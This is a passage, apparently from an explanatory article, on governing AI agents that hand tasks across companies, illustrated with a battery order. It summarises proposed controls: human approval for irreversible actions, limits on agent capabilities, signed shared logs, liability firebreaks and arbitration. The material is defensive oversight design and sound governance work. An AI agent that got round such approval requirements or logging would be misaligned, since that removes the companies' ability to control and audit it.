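The agreement should also say how disputes will be resolved. Reid and colleagues recommend choosing arbitrators, deciding what counts as evidence and specifying which reading of a disputed term prevails. For the battery order, the rules could give the manufacturer's signed instruction priority over B's version. They could also presume that a company is at fault if it fails to produce a log it promised to keep, because otherwise the company with the most complete log may get the most blame.

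Tomašev and colleagues suggest deciding part of this before each handoff with a "liability firebreak". Either B's company would accept full liability for everything that happened further down the chain, or B would stop and ask the manufacturer for new authority. This would give the manufacturer one company to hold responsible. But a small procurement firm's promise to cover a $360,000 loss is worth little unless the firm has the money or insurance to cover it.

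### Who can put these controls in place

Reid and colleagues divide their controls for federated governance among the companies that run agents, the agreement between them and the infrastructure they share. Their main controls for handoffs are these:

| Who can act | Controls |
|---|---|
| Each company, for its own agents | Require a person's approval for expensive or irreversible actions; keep each partner's information separate; filter outgoing messages; limit what an agent can do; test against simulated partners |
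| All the companies, through their agreement | Define important terms; require joint tests; set standards of conduct; share incident reports; plan a joint response to data leaks; choose arbitrators and cancellation rules |
| The operator of the shared platform | Enforce message formats; verify identities; provide a test environment; keep a log that combines the companies' signed records; trace where data came from; have agents acknowledge terms; delay final commitments |

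The agreement and the platform matter most for problems that no company can solve alone. For example, the manufacturer can limit what A may order, but it cannot make the supplier keep a log. A platform operator can require every company that trades on the platform to keep one.

Differences between vendors make this harder. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built with tools from Microsoft, AWS and Google may not be able to use the same infrastructure if the vendors adopt different standards or implement the same standard differently. A platform could translate between them, but translation can change a condition.

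Extra checks also put careful companies at a disadvantage if competitors that skip the checks are faster and cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want mandatory minimum checks for certain tasks, such as financial transactions. They accept that for small, routine tasks, the checks may cost more than the work is worth.

The four companies in the battery order could start with contracts between direct partners, without a platform or a joint agreement. The manufacturer could sign its instruction and require the procurement firm, by contract, to pass on the ban unchanged and return the supplier's signed acceptance. The procurement firm could put the same terms in its contract with the supplier, and the supplier could do the same with the freight company. Each company would need to persuade only its direct partner, although a large supplier might refuse a small buyer's terms.
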